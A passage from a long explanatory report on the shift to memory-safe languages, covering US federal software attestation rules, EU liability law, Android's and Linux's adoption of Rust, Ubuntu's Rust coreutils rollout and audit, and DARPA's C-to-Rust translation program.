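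The criticism that the agencies ignored other bugs is weaker, because the list of bad practices also covers default passwords, missing multi-factor authentication and two kinds of injection attack, in which a program runs a user's input as a command. Outsiders often have to rely on vendors for data, since vendors do not always record the cause of a vulnerability when they publish it. ONCD asked vendors to include the cause, and CISA and the FBI listed omitting it as a bad practice.

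### Federal purchasing rules

Advice from a very large customer can influence suppliers if the customer also changes what it buys. The US government had started changing what it bought in response to the SolarWinds attack, before NSA published its first information sheet. In that attack, hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software, and several federal agencies installed the update.

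In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which told the government to define secure development practices and buy software only from companies that followed them. The standards agency NIST described the practices in its Secure Software Development Framework. In September 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to get signed statements from software producers that they followed some of these practices. CISA then wrote a common form for these statements. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), agencies had to obtain the statement before using certain third-party software. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) dates the standardized government-wide process to 2024.

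The form mainly covered how a company protected and checked its development work. The company stated, for example, that it secured the computers on which it built its software, tracked where its components came from and used automated tools to look for vulnerabilities. It did not have to say which programming language it used or whether it had a memory safety roadmap, so a company that wrote everything in C could sign truthfully. This was the closest federal purchasing came to requiring a memory-safe language, and it fell well short.

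On 16 January 2025, Biden signed another order to make the statements harder to fake. Suppliers would have to send CISA evidence along with their statements, and the government would add this requirement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for federal contracts. President Trump removed these instructions in an order of 6 June 2025, which, like Biden's, did not require a memory-safe language. Many in the industry took the removal as a sign that the administration disliked the form itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

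OMB withdrew the requirement common to all agencies on 23 January 2026, three weeks after the roadmap date. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, its director, Vought (2026), called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and neglected insecure hardware. Each agency must now decide what assurance it needs. It must still keep an inventory of its software and hardware, and it may continue to use the form. The memo contains nothing about programming languages or memory safety.

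Industry opinion was less hostile to the form than Vought's memo might suggest. SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure development, had complained mainly that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, its executive director, Lipner, wrote that the group did not find the form especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the requirements already. That is also a reason to doubt that the form changed much at such companies. It would have affected weaker suppliers, about which there is little public evidence. Cyber Daily's *Trump administration rescinds ‘unproven and burdensome’ Biden-era secure software initiative* (2026) reported dismay among experts at the withdrawal.

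Morrison Foerster expected the new arrangement to create more uncertainty for suppliers, because agencies can now set different requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) noted that agencies also have more discretion over whether to require a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components.

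An agency could presumably use the same freedom to ask its suppliers for a memory safety roadmap. But it would be acting alone, and most civilian agencies have far less buying power than the Pentagon, which had too little to sustain its rule requiring Ada.

### Liability in Europe

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to nearly all software and connected devices sold in the EU, apart from products such as cars and medical devices that have their own rules. It came into force in December 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to assess the security risks of a product as they design it, release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities,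 and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. A company that breaks the core requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The act doesn't mention any programming language. It requires manufacturers to limit the ways into a product and to use suitable techniques for reducing the impact of an attack, and a well-protected C program can probably meet both requirements. A manufacturer therefore doesn't have to switch languages, but its memory bugs will become more expensive. When attackers exploit one, the manufacturer must report it to the authorities and fix it urgently, and it must keep supplying fixes for years after the sale. Under the American guidance, a company that shipped such bugs risked little more than damage to its reputation.

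Under the new Product Liability Directive, people harmed by defective software can also claim compensation from its manufacturer. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. These can include security requirements, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could help a claimant win. Manufacturers can't use contract terms to escape this liability, although they have commonly tried to do so in software licenses.

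The directive covers only some of the harm that memory bugs cause. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data. A hospital that loses money because attackers exploited a buffer overflow would have to rely on its contract or on other national law. Free software that developers supply outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product it sells is responsible for the result.

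American companies had feared similar liability at home. Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, reported that stakeholders saw the list of bad practices as a possible starting point for software liability in the United States. The list may matter more in Europe. No court has yet had to decide under the new directive whether writing a new product in C can make it defective. The test for defectiveness includes the safety a person has a right to expect, and a claimant's lawyer could point out that CISA and the FBI called writing new products in C dangerous in 2024.

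## Android: safe languages for new code

Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages around 2019, several years before the 2023 roadmap guidance advised companies to do so. The team used Java, Kotlin (a language that works closely with Java) and, from Android 12 onward, Rust. It left most of the operating system's existing C and C++ in place, and in December 2022 Google said it did not aim to convert that code to Rust.

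The number of serious memory vulnerabilities that Google reported in Android each year fell from 223 in 2019 to an estimated 36 in 2024, even though most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024.

### Why bugs in old code become rarer

Developers and outside researchers keep finding bugs in code that people use, and each fix removes one for good. If nobody adds new bugs, fewer remain every year. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) treats this as exponential decay, like that of a radioactive material. If λ is the average time between a bug entering the code and its fix, the share of bugs still present after t years is

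e^(−t/λ)

and half of the bugs are gone after about 0.69 × λ.

The idea rests partly on *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), which studied 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and Chromium. It is hard to tell when a bug entered a program, so the researchers estimated the date from each project's version history. They checked this method against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins others had already traced. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years, which gives a half-life of 1,041 days. In Chromium the average was 758 days. An exponential curve fitted the data well for lifetimes of up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98 percent of the cases.

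Five-year-old code has a vulnerability density 3.4 times lower than new code when calculated from the study's average vulnerability lifetime, and 7.4 times lower when calculated from the shorter lifetimes Google has observed in Android and Chromium.

Suppose that the bugs in a C++ codebase have a half-life of two years, so people find and fix about 29 percent of them each year. If new code adds 100 memory bugs a year, the year-end total settles at 241, when people fix as many bugs each year as new code adds. The team then moves 90 percent of its new code to a safe language, which we assume for simplicity adds no memory bugs.

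| Year | New memory bugs | Found and fixed | Left at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 100 | 100 | 241 |
| 1 | 10 | 74 | 178 |
| 2 | 10 | 55 | 133 |
| 4 | 10 | 33 | 78 |
| 6 | 10 | 21 | 51 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 31 |

The team here hasn't rewritten any old code, but after six years it finds about a fifth as many memory bugs each year as before. The number never drops below ten a year, because some new code is still written in C++ and keeps adding bugs.

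Rewriting the old code would do much less. Suppose the same project is 20 years old, has grown by the same amount every year, and rewrites everything older than five years but still writes new code in C++. It would replace three quarters of its code but remove only about 18 percent of its remaining memory bugs. With 100 new bugs added each year, the total would climb back to 241.

Google ran a more realistic simulation, with settings close to those of Android and other Google projects. The simulated codebase doubled every six years, bugs lasted 2.5 years on average, and new code moved to safe languages over ten years, fastest in the middle of that period. The amount of unsafe code still grew, but memory vulnerabilities dropped steeply by the final year because most of the unsafe code was old by then.

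One weakness of the model is that it counts only bugs that someone eventually found, since undiscovered bugs have no measured lifetime. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite earlier research in which the rate of discovery either did not fall over time or may have fallen because people searched less. If a new tool makes searching much easier, as AI scanners may be doing, people could find many old bugs at once.

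The same study also found that the vulnerabilities developers fix are getting older, by about 43 days per year. The researchers thought it more likely that projects were adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they removed them than that developers were catching up with a backlog, which should have changed the shape of the curve but had not. This is compatible with Google's argument, which is about what happens once the additions stop, but it means that a growing C++ project can't rely on age alone to reduce its vulnerabilities.

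The speed of decay also varies widely between projects. Half of Chromium's vulnerabilities lasted less than 1.6 years, while the median for OpenSSL was nearly seven years, so OpenSSL's developers would have to wait much longer for the same benefit.

Independent evidence supports the point about age. Shi, Zou and colleagues followed the operating system OpenBSD over 22 years and Firefox over nine in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both became less vulnerable, although today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

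### Android's record since 2019

Google's counts come from Android's security bulletins and cover vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, reported by Google staff or by outsiders through its reward program. The last column below is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Year | Memory vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
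| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (estimate) | 24% | about 115 |

The 2024 count is an estimate because Google published it in September, when the actual count was 27. In November 2025, Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share had fallen below 20 percent for the first time. That figure covers both Google's own code and third-party open-source code in Android. The year was not over, but Google expected little change because Android has a 90-day patch window.

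The memory-safety share fell partly because other vulnerabilities roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022. If those had stayed at 70 a year, the share in 2024 would have been about 34 percent instead of 24. Most of the decline therefore came from a drop in memory-safety vulnerabilities, which the raw counts show better than the percentages.

The memory bugs that disappeared were also the most severe kind. In 2022 memory bugs made up 36 percent of Android's vulnerabilities but 86 percent of the critical ones and 89 percent of those that attackers could exploit remotely. A typical permissions bug exposes one kind of information to an app already on the phone, whereas a memory bug can let an attacker do anything the program containing it can do.

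It is harder to say how much of the fall came from the change of languages. If people find the same fraction of the remaining bugs each year, the yearly count can't fall faster than the number of old bugs does. Using Google's average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years, a team that wrote no memory-unsafe code after 2019 would still have had about 67 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2022 and 30 in 2024. Android came close to those numbers, with 85 and 36, while its developers were still writing plenty of C++. Something besides the change of languages probably helped, unless the 2019 count was unusually high.

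Google also noticed that the results were better than its simulation had predicted, and suggested that its work on the old code might be the reason. Over those years it had increased fuzzing (automated testing with random input), added tools that detect memory errors on phones in use, and introduced Scudo, a hardened memory allocator (the part of the system that assigns memory to programs). In 2022 it acknowledged that correlation is not causation, but argued that other projects had used such tools without a big change in the kinds of vulnerabilities they had. That is a fair argument for treating the switch as a major cause, though not the only one.

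Rust can't explain much of the early decline. Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version in which most new code was memory-safe, but most of that safe code was Java and Kotlin. Rust made up only about 21 percent of the new native code (code compiled directly for the processor, here C, C++ and Rust). In 2024, Google's developers added about as many lines of Rust to Android as of C++, after subtracting deletions, and in the first nine months of 2025 they added slightly more Rust than C++.

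Google does not appear to have published the share of Android vulnerabilities that were memory-safety bugs in 2026. The monthly totals of fixed vulnerabilities are a poor substitute because they cover bugs of every type and vary widely. Google fixed 129 in March, the most in one month since April 2018 (TechRepublic, *Google's Biggest Android Security Update in Years Fixes 129 Bugs*, 2026), but only 25 in October (Arghire, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, 2026) and then 216 in November (Abdullahi, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The totals also include bugs in chip makers' software. The March total, for example, included a flaw in a Qualcomm graphics component that affected 234 chipsets and that attackers were already exploiting.

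Serious flaws still appear. The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026) reported that two of the 85 flaws fixed in a December release could let an attacker run code on a phone without any action by its user.

### A buffer overflow in Rust code

In 2025 Google came close to shipping its first memory vulnerability in Android's Rust code. The bug, CVE-2025-48530, was in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes AVIF images. Image decoders are a common target because a phone may process a picture that a stranger sent. Unsafe Rust code in the library could write past the end of a buffer. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the bug had a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 and could have let an attacker run code remotely.

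The code never reached a public release. Google gave the bug a CVE number anyway, so that the fix would get high priority and its staff could track it. The August 2025 update included the patch.

Even if the code had shipped, Scudo would have kept an attacker from taking control of the decoder, though not from crashing it. Scudo surrounds some allocations with guard pages, which are stretches of memory that no program may access. Because the overflow was linear, writing one byte after another past the end of the buffer, it had to run into the guard page, where the processor stopped the program.

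The crashes also helped Google find the bug, since without guard pages the overflow might have damaged memory unnoticed. However, the crash reports did not make clear that an overflow was responsible, which slowed the response until Google improved the reports. Scudo is Android's default allocator, and in late 2025 Google was still working with phone makers to make it mandatory.

In this case, the protection came from a mitigation rather than the language. Google has since kept its mitigations and added lessons on unsafe code to its Rust course.

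### How much safer Rust has been

Vander Stoep used the near-miss to estimate Rust's vulnerability density. Android had about five million lines of Rust and one known memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million lines. Rust's density is therefore about 5,000 times lower, which Google reports more cautiously as a reduction of more than 1,000 times.

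An estimate based on one bug is imprecise, but the gap is so wide that this matters little. If Google had found five such bugs, the density would still be 1,000 times lower. The estimate may also be too low because the code is new. Android had only 1.5 million lines of Rust at the end of 2022, so most of the five million were less than three years old, and people had had less time to find bugs in them. If bugs in Rust go undiscovered for as long as Google's 2.5-year average, roughly half of them would have been found by November 2025, and the actual total would be about two.

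The figure for C and C++ may also be too high to represent ordinary code. When Google gave a similar number in 2022, it said the number applied to "many" components, such as media, Bluetooth and NFC (the short-range radio used for payments). These components handle data from outside the phone, so researchers examine them closely. If typical C++ in Android had a tenth as many vulnerabilities, and the Rust code had two bugs instead of one, Rust's rate would still be 250 times lower. A fairer test would compare Rust with C++ that the same teams wrote in the same years, but Google's figure for C++ is historical.

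It seems safe to say that Android's Rust code has had hundreds of times fewer known memory vulnerabilities per line than its C and C++ code, though the exact factor means little. Google also used Rust for code where bugs could do harm, including, by 2022, cryptographic key storage, encrypted address lookups and ultra-wideband radio. Still, Microsoft's FORGE Lab found bugs in Rust's standard library in 2026, so a determined search can turn up more bugs in Rust code.

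The same data suggest that unsafe Rust is less dangerous than C. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code, some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. At the historical density of vulnerabilities in C and C++, those lines would contain around 200, but Google knows of one. One likely reason is that reviewers examine unsafe blocks with particular care. The ultra-wideband software had only two such blocks in 2022, and the extra attention to one helped Google find a possible timing bug.

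### Fewer rollbacks and faster reviews

Google expected Rust to improve security, but was surprised that it also seemed to speed up development. Medium and large changes written in Rust were rolled back about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++. Developers roll back, or withdraw, a change after it causes an unexpected problem, which can delay other teams and lead to more reviews. Rust changes also needed about 20 percent fewer revisions and spent about 25 percent less time in code review, where other programmers check a change before accepting it.

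Google compared only changes by Android platform developers, many of whom write both languages, and grouped the changes by size. Rust fits slightly more functionality into each line, so comparing changes of the same size favors C++.

But nobody assigned programmers or tasks to a language at random. Programmers who choose Rust may be more skilled or motivated. Rust also tends to go into new components, while many C++ changes modify old ones, where a small mistake can break something that other code depends on. Such changes would be riskier in any language, and sorting them by size doesn't correct for this.

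The first explanation is weaker because Rust's rollback rate kept falling between 2023 and 2025, as more programmers took up the language. If the advantage came mainly from a few enthusiasts, it should have shrunk. The second explanation remains plausible. Rust probably reduces rollbacks, since its compiler catches mistakes that would otherwise appear later, but the real effect could be well below fourfold.

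The saving in review time is less certain. It was clearest for large changes, while small ones took a similar time in both languages. Most of the improvement came between 2023 and 2024, and Google suspects that its team had become better at Rust, so a company that is just starting may not see faster reviews right away. These measurements leave out what Google spent on training and tools.

Safe code also saved some memory and time. Programs often run risky C++ in a sandbox, which uses extra memory and slows them down. When the Chromium team replaced a C++ QR code generator with one in Rust, it could remove the sandbox, and the generator became 20 times faster. The ultra-wideband software saved several megabytes of memory because it could share a process with other code.

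### What made the strategy possible

Google owns Android and can decide how its own developers write new parts of it. According to the documentation of the Android Open Source Project, through which Google publishes the system's code, Rust should become the preferred choice for most new native projects. Once Google had added Rust to Android's build system, which turns the source code into a finished operating system, teams could use it without each having to solve the same technical problems.

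Google also developed a Rust course and built tools, such as Crubit and autocxx, that help Rust and C++ code call each other. In 2024 it gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to improve this interoperability. New Android code constantly has to use old code. Without good interoperability, a team would have to rewrite everything its new component touched or stay with C++.

Introducing a safe language takes a lot of work where the groundwork is missing, as it was for the modem in Google's Pixel phones. The modem runs its own firmware, tens of megabytes of mostly C and C++, and Google's Project Zero team had shown that attackers could take control of it over the internet. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* (April 2026) describes how engineers used Rust to replace the part of the Pixel 10's modem firmware that reads DNS responses, the messages that translate names into network addresses.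 Phones rely on DNS even for functions such as call forwarding.

The engineers chose an existing open-source Rust library, which they had to change so that it could run without an operating system. It depended on more than 30 other packages, which they also had to fit into the firmware's build system. The new code took up 371 kilobytes, which was acceptable in this modem but would be too much for many smaller devices. The Rust code reads each response and then calls the old C functions to store the result.

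At first, the modem became slower and used more power because the build had accidentally replaced its functions for copying and filling memory with slower, general-purpose ones from Rust's support code. The engineers fixed this with a one-line script. The rest of the modem remains mostly memory-unsafe, but Google can now add more Rust components with less effort.

This project replaced old code, so Google does not apply its rule about new code rigidly. Its firmware advice is to start with new code and the most security-critical existing code. Chromium has replaced the components that read PNG images, web fonts and JSON data, and Google has also rewritten the old image library giflib. The decay model supports such exceptions when a component is small and exposed to attackers, because waiting several years for its bugs to surface is risky. For the C++ that stays, Google uses measures such as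 hardened libraries.

The strategy also depends on people continuing to find and fix bugs, and a phone that no longer receives updates keeps every bug it had. Google doesn't have full control here either, since other companies make most Android phones and write the drivers for their chips. The comparison of Rust and C++ volumes covers only Google's own code, and Google can't decide by itself which language a chip maker uses.

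## Linux and Ubuntu: switching where no one can give orders

Google can tell Android's developers which language to use for new code, but nobody has that power over the Linux kernel. *Rust for Linux* (Ojeda, 2025) reports that about 1,900 developers contributed to the kernel in one nine-week cycle in 2024, with support from some 200 companies. Linus Torvalds, who started the project, decides what goes into the official version, and maintainers look after its parts. But most contributors work for someone else or for free, so neither Torvalds nor the maintainers can make anyone learn Rust. Canonical, the company behind the Linux-based operating system Ubuntu, chooses which programs Ubuntu installs but depends on outside projects to write most of them.

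The kernel's developers allowed Rust for new parts and left the existing C code in place. Canonical replaced a set of finished C tools with Rust versions.

### The dispute over the kernel's Rust interfaces

Torvalds accepted the first Rust support for Linux 6.1 in 2022, as an experiment that the developers could still undo. The aim was to learn whether Rust was worth the tradeoffs "technically, procedurally and socially" (Ojeda, 2025, *rust: conclude the Rust experiment*), and the social side caused the most trouble.

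A Rust driver (the code that operates a device) has to use the kernel's C functions, which come with rules. For example, a driver must not free a buffer while the device is still writing to it. In C, such rules are often written only in comments or known only to the maintainer. The Rust developers write a layer around the C functions that expresses the rules as types, so the compiler rejects a driver that breaks them. The layer looks strange, as one of its defenders conceded on the kernel's mailing list, but it lets driver developers write ordinary safe Rust.

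In January 2025 Abdiel Janulgue submitted such a layer for direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device move data to and from memory without the processor. Almost every useful driver needs DMA. Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the C code for DMA, replied "No rust code in kernel/dma, please", although the patch put nothing in that directory. According to Corbet (2025), in *Resistance to Rust abstractions for DMA mapping*, the Rust developers offered to maintain the layer themselves, but Hellwig still refused and told them to keep such code in their own drivers. They would then have had to fix every driver separately whenever the DMA code changed.

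Hellwig objected to any second language in the kernel, not to Rust in particular. Kernel developers often improve the whole project by changing an internal function and all the code that calls it. Bottomley (2025) pointed out in the mailing list thread "Rust kernel policy" that the Rust layer encodes the rules of the C functions, so a routine change to those functions can break it. A developer who doesn't know Rust then can't repair it.

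In *Re: Rust kernel policy*, Hellwig (2025) described the mixed-language projects he had worked on as a nightmare in which people kept rewriting parts from one language to the other and back. He also questioned the purpose of the Rust experiment. If the goal was memory safety, he argued, the existing C code needed the work, and core maintainers were resisting even simple measures there, such as checks for integer overflow. Using Rust to make drivers easier to write would add to the load on the overworked people who maintained the code underneath them. Hellwig was comfortable with Rust and wanted a more memory-safe kernel, but warned that he would spend his spare time elsewhere if the kernel became an uncontrolled mixture of languages.

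Torvalds (2025) replied in the same thread that maintainers control their own code but not who uses it. He said they could ignore Rust, and the Rust developers would repair their layer whenever the C side changed. But maintainers who ignored Rust would have no say in it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, answered the question about purpose. He argued that new drivers in Rust would have far fewer of the bugs that kept turning up in C, which would benefit everyone.

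Torvalds's promise is harder to keep than it sounds. milesrout (2025), in *Better if included in Linux repo itself*, quoted the Rust team's policy that developers should not normally make a change they know will break the build, including the Rust parts. A C developer may therefore have to fix the Rust layer or wait for someone who can. The Rust side pointed out that the fix might be a single call in the layer, with no change to the drivers above it. A commenter in the thread objected that most kernel developers wouldn't know how to do even that. Changes in behavior are worse, because the C and Rust code may both still compile and the Rust drivers may fail later.

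Hellwig was right that a second language creates lasting work. Torvalds assigned that work to the people who wanted the language, which seems fair, but there were few of them. In December 2025, Ojeda counted about seven active core members and 30 maintainers and reviewers on the Rust side, in a project with roughly 1,800 maintainers. If the Rust developers fall behind, C developers will have to wait for them or do the work themselves.

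The DMA layer went into Linux 6.15 later that year. By December, Kroah-Hartman had seen far fewer problems between the core kernel and Rust drivers than he had feared. This was a limited test, though, because the kernel still had only a handful of Rust drivers.

### After the experiment

Kernel maintainers ended the Rust experiment at their annual summit in Tokyo in December 2025. LWN's *Leading items* (2025) reports that Torvalds thought it was time after nearly five years, and that Kroah-Hartman cited growing support from compiler developers. "There was zero pushback", the maintainer Steven Rostedt said, according to Slashdot's *Rust in Linux's Kernel 'is No Longer Experimental'*. David Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, expected the change to help people argue for more Rust resources at their companies, which matters because the project can't assign staff itself. Linux 7.0, released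 in April 2026, was the first version without the experimental label, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Kernel 7.0 Is a Bit More Rusty* (2026).

Rust still had a small place in the kernel. Airlie thought the core should not depend on it for another year or two. One obstacle was that the main Rust compiler does not support every processor Linux runs on. Two projects were trying to compile Rust with GCC, a compiler collection that already supports most of those processors. Torvalds relied on others to help him resolve conflicting changes to Rust code because he was less sure of his abilities there.

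Airlie came closest to giving an order by saying that the graphics subsystem was "about a year away" from refusing new drivers in C. Maintainers can reject drivers written in C, although they can't make anyone write one in Rust.

tux3 (2026), in *Lines by C vs Rust*, a comment on LWN, counted the code in four successive kernel releases:

| Linux version | Lines of Rust | Lines of C | Rust's share of the total |
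|---|---|---|---|
| 6.16 | 26,999 | 35,518,738 | 0.08% |
| 6.17 | 32,699 | 35,682,999 | 0.09% |
| 6.18 | 49,466 | 35,825,868 | 0.14% |
| 6.19 (February 2026) | 108,478 | 36,134,877 | 0.30% |

Part of the jump in 6.19 probably comes from syn, an existing Rust library that the developers copied into the kernel. Ojeda found that Rust code grew more than fourfold in the year to December 2025, not counting such copied code. But between versions 6.16 and 6.19, C grew by about 616,000 lines, over seven times as much as Rust did. Linux is far behind Android, where most new code is already in safe languages.

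### The first vulnerability in kernel Rust code

At the Tokyo summit, Kroah-Hartman noted that kernel Rust code had not yet received a CVE number. It got its first within days, on 16 December 2025. The bug was in the Rust version of Binder, the driver through which Android's programs communicate with each other. (Google had also begun shipping another Rust driver, ashmem, on Android phones.)

Binder keeps a "death list" of requests from programs to be notified when another program ends. Each entry holds pointers to the entries before and after it, so removing one means changing its neighbors' pointers. If two threads do this at once, they can corrupt the list. The removal was therefore an unsafe operation, and the programmer had justified it in a comment by stating that an entry is always in its owner's list or in no list.

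OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) describes how this assumption failed. When Binder discarded an owner, it locked the list, moved all its entries to a temporary list, released the lock and then went through the temporary list. Another thread could meanwhile take the lock and remove an entry as if it were still in the original list, so that both threads changed the same pointers. Because the operation was unsafe, the compiler could not catch the mistake.

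News reports understated how serious the bug could be. It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* said that attackers could not use it to steal data or run code. But OSV lists a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, which assumes a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Nobody appears to have used the bug to steal data or run code, but corrupted pointers are a common starting point for such attacks.

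It's FOSS also pointed out that Kroah-Hartman had announced the bug alongside more than 150 vulnerabilities in C code. This does not show that Rust is safer, because Rust was only 0.14 percent of Linux 6.18, so one vulnerability in about 150 was more than its share. But the comparison is also unfair to Rust, because it covers only the batch with Rust's first vulnerability and leaves out the earlier batches, which had none. A single bug in so little code can't show whether Rust is safer, and Android's record is much better evidence.

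### Ubuntu's new command-line tools

In March 2025, Canonical announced a plan to replace Ubuntu's GNU core utilities, or coreutils, with uutils, an existing Rust version of the same tools. Coreutils are small C programs such as "ls", which lists files, "cp", which copies them, and "date". People type these commands by hand, and many scripts run them. Canonical chose uutils mainly for security, not speed, and did not call the GNU tools outdated or unsafe, according to Linux.org.ru's *Ubuntu 26.10 полностью переводит Coreutils на Rust и лицензию MIT после аудита* (2026).

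Ubuntu's plan included a tool called oxidizr, which let people try the Rust programs while keeping backups of the old ones. In October 2025 Canonical made uutils the default in Ubuntu 25.10, an interim release, to test it widely before the long-term release of April 2026.

Within weeks, users learned that some machines had stopped checking for updates. Ubuntu records the time of its last automatic upgrade by changing the date on an empty file. A daily script reads that date with the command "date -r", which should return the file's date instead of the current time. OSTechNix explained that the uutils version of "date" accepted the "-r" option but had no code to carry it out, so it returned the current time. The script then calculated that no time had passed since the last upgrade and did nothing.

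A date bug in Rust coreutils, a project meant to improve security, kept some Ubuntu 25.10 computers from getting security fixes because they stopped updating themselves. The bug affected desktops, servers, cloud machines and container images, and it produced no error message to expose it at once. In *Unattended upgrades broken in 25.10 due to Rust coreutils date bug*, Rainer-Harbach (2025) asked how the affected machines would receive the corrected "date" if they were no longer updating automatically. Ubuntu gave administrators a command to run by hand.

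Other tools caused trouble. UbuntuHandbook's *Ubuntu Announced How to Fix for 25.10 Automatic Updates* (2025) lists a startup menu that failed to find other operating systems on the same computer, a "who" command that did not show who was logged in, and a terminal settings command whose unusual output broke interactive programs. Other software relies on many small details of how the GNU tools behave, and a replacement has to reproduce them all.

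### The audit

Canonical hired the security firm Zellic to examine uutils because its own security review had raised serious concerns. The first round, in December 2025 and January 2026, covered the most sensitive tools and produced 73 findings. Zellic's summary in Coopersmith (2026), *Security audit of rust-coreutils*, lists seven of them as critical and 11 as high in severity. The second round covered the remaining tools and produced 40 more. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* said in April that uutils developers had fixed the vast majority of the 113 issues. Canonical also disclosed 44 CVEs. Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, complained that Canonical had put the statement about fixes in bold type without going into detail.

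One important group of bugs came from the gap between checking a file and using it. Suppose an administrator's script deletes a folder that an ordinary user can modify. The delete command checks that an item is a normal folder, then opens it by name. If the user replaces the folder with a link to a system directory between those two steps, the command may delete system files instead. Programmers prevent this by opening the folder once and using that open folder for all further work, without looking up its name again. Uutils had code for this, but one advisory in GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Uucore package* (2026) reports that it was active only on Linux, which left macOS and FreeBSD exposed.

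Rust's compiler can't control what other programs do to files on a disk. Arthur, in *What 44 CVEs Tell You About Rust's Safety Boundary*, notes that the borrow checker caught none of the 44 vulnerabilities. The same is true of any bug in code that compiled, including a memory bug in an unsafe block, so this doesn't establish the common claim that none of the 44 was a memory bug. The claim is plausible, given the races and logic errors that people have described, but confirming it requires checking the individual advisories.

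The move also brought in outside code. In the discussion below Ubuntu's post, a reader counted 523 entries in the file that lists the packages uutils uses, and asked whether anyone had audited them. Some may be there only for testing or other operating systems. But Zellic wrote in its report that it had not evaluated the build process or Ubuntu's packaging, and a Canonical developer replied that supply-chain security was still an active project.

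Google's decay model helps explain why Canonical gained so little at first. People had been finding and fixing bugs in the GNU tools for decades, so there were probably few memory bugs left for Rust to prevent. Uutils had seen far less use and still had ordinary bugs that no one had found. The maintainers of curl, another mature C tool, have refused a rewrite. New kernel drivers mostly avoid the problems of replacing mature code because no existing software depends on how an older driver behaved. Binder, a Rust rewrite of a working C driver, was an exception.

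Uutils should improve as people fix its bugs, and Rust will prevent most new memory bugs. Nobody knows how many serious memory bugs the GNU tools would have had in the coming years, so it is unclear whether the switch will prove worth the disruption. Canonical could have spared its users some of that disruption by commissioning the audit before it made uutils the default, although an audit might not have caught the "date" bug.

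Canonical kept the GNU versions of "cp", "mv" and "rm", which copy, move and delete files, in its long-term release, Ubuntu 26.04, because of the file races. *Move all utilities to use rust-coreutils as provider* (Johnsson, 2026) listed two more commands that still came from GNU at the end of May. Canonical moved the last command, "cp", to the Rust version on 17 August. It released Ubuntu 26.10 with a full set of Rust tools on 15 October (Rudra, 2026, *Ubuntu 26.10 Has Come Out as a Rust-Packed Interim Release*).

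In June, Microsoft released command-line tools for Windows based on uutils, according to OMG! Ubuntu's *Topic: coreutils*. Holwerda (2026), in *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils*, was hesitant about replacing well-tested programs but thought users of Fedora, another Linux system, would benefit because Ubuntu's users would work out the problems first.

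## DARPA's program to translate C into Rust automatically

Google and the Linux kernel's developers left most of their old C code in place. Rewriting such code by hand may cost $1,000 a line. DARPA wants software to do most of the rewriting. Its TRACTOR program, short for "Translating All C to Rust", funds six teams that build automatic translators. According to the program's web page, *TRACTOR*, the resulting Rust should match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's code.

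Wallach proposed to DARPA the idea of replacing C in December 2022. The agency announced TRACTOR in July 2024, and work began in June 2025. Chatbots could already translate C into Rust on request, but in DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024) Wallach called the results "often very good, but not always". The teams include Intel, the University of Washington, the software firm Galois with three partners, and a group of four universities led by Wisconsin–Madison. Their approaches range from machine learning to programming-language theory. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the translators.

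### Why a mechanical translation stays unsafe

Wallach's keynote illustrates the difficulty with a short C program that prints "Hello" and a name using the line `printf("Hello, %s\n", argv[1]);`. Here `argv[1]` points to the first word the user typed after the program's name. If the user typed nothing after the name, that pointer is null, and printing it is undefined behavior that can crash the program.

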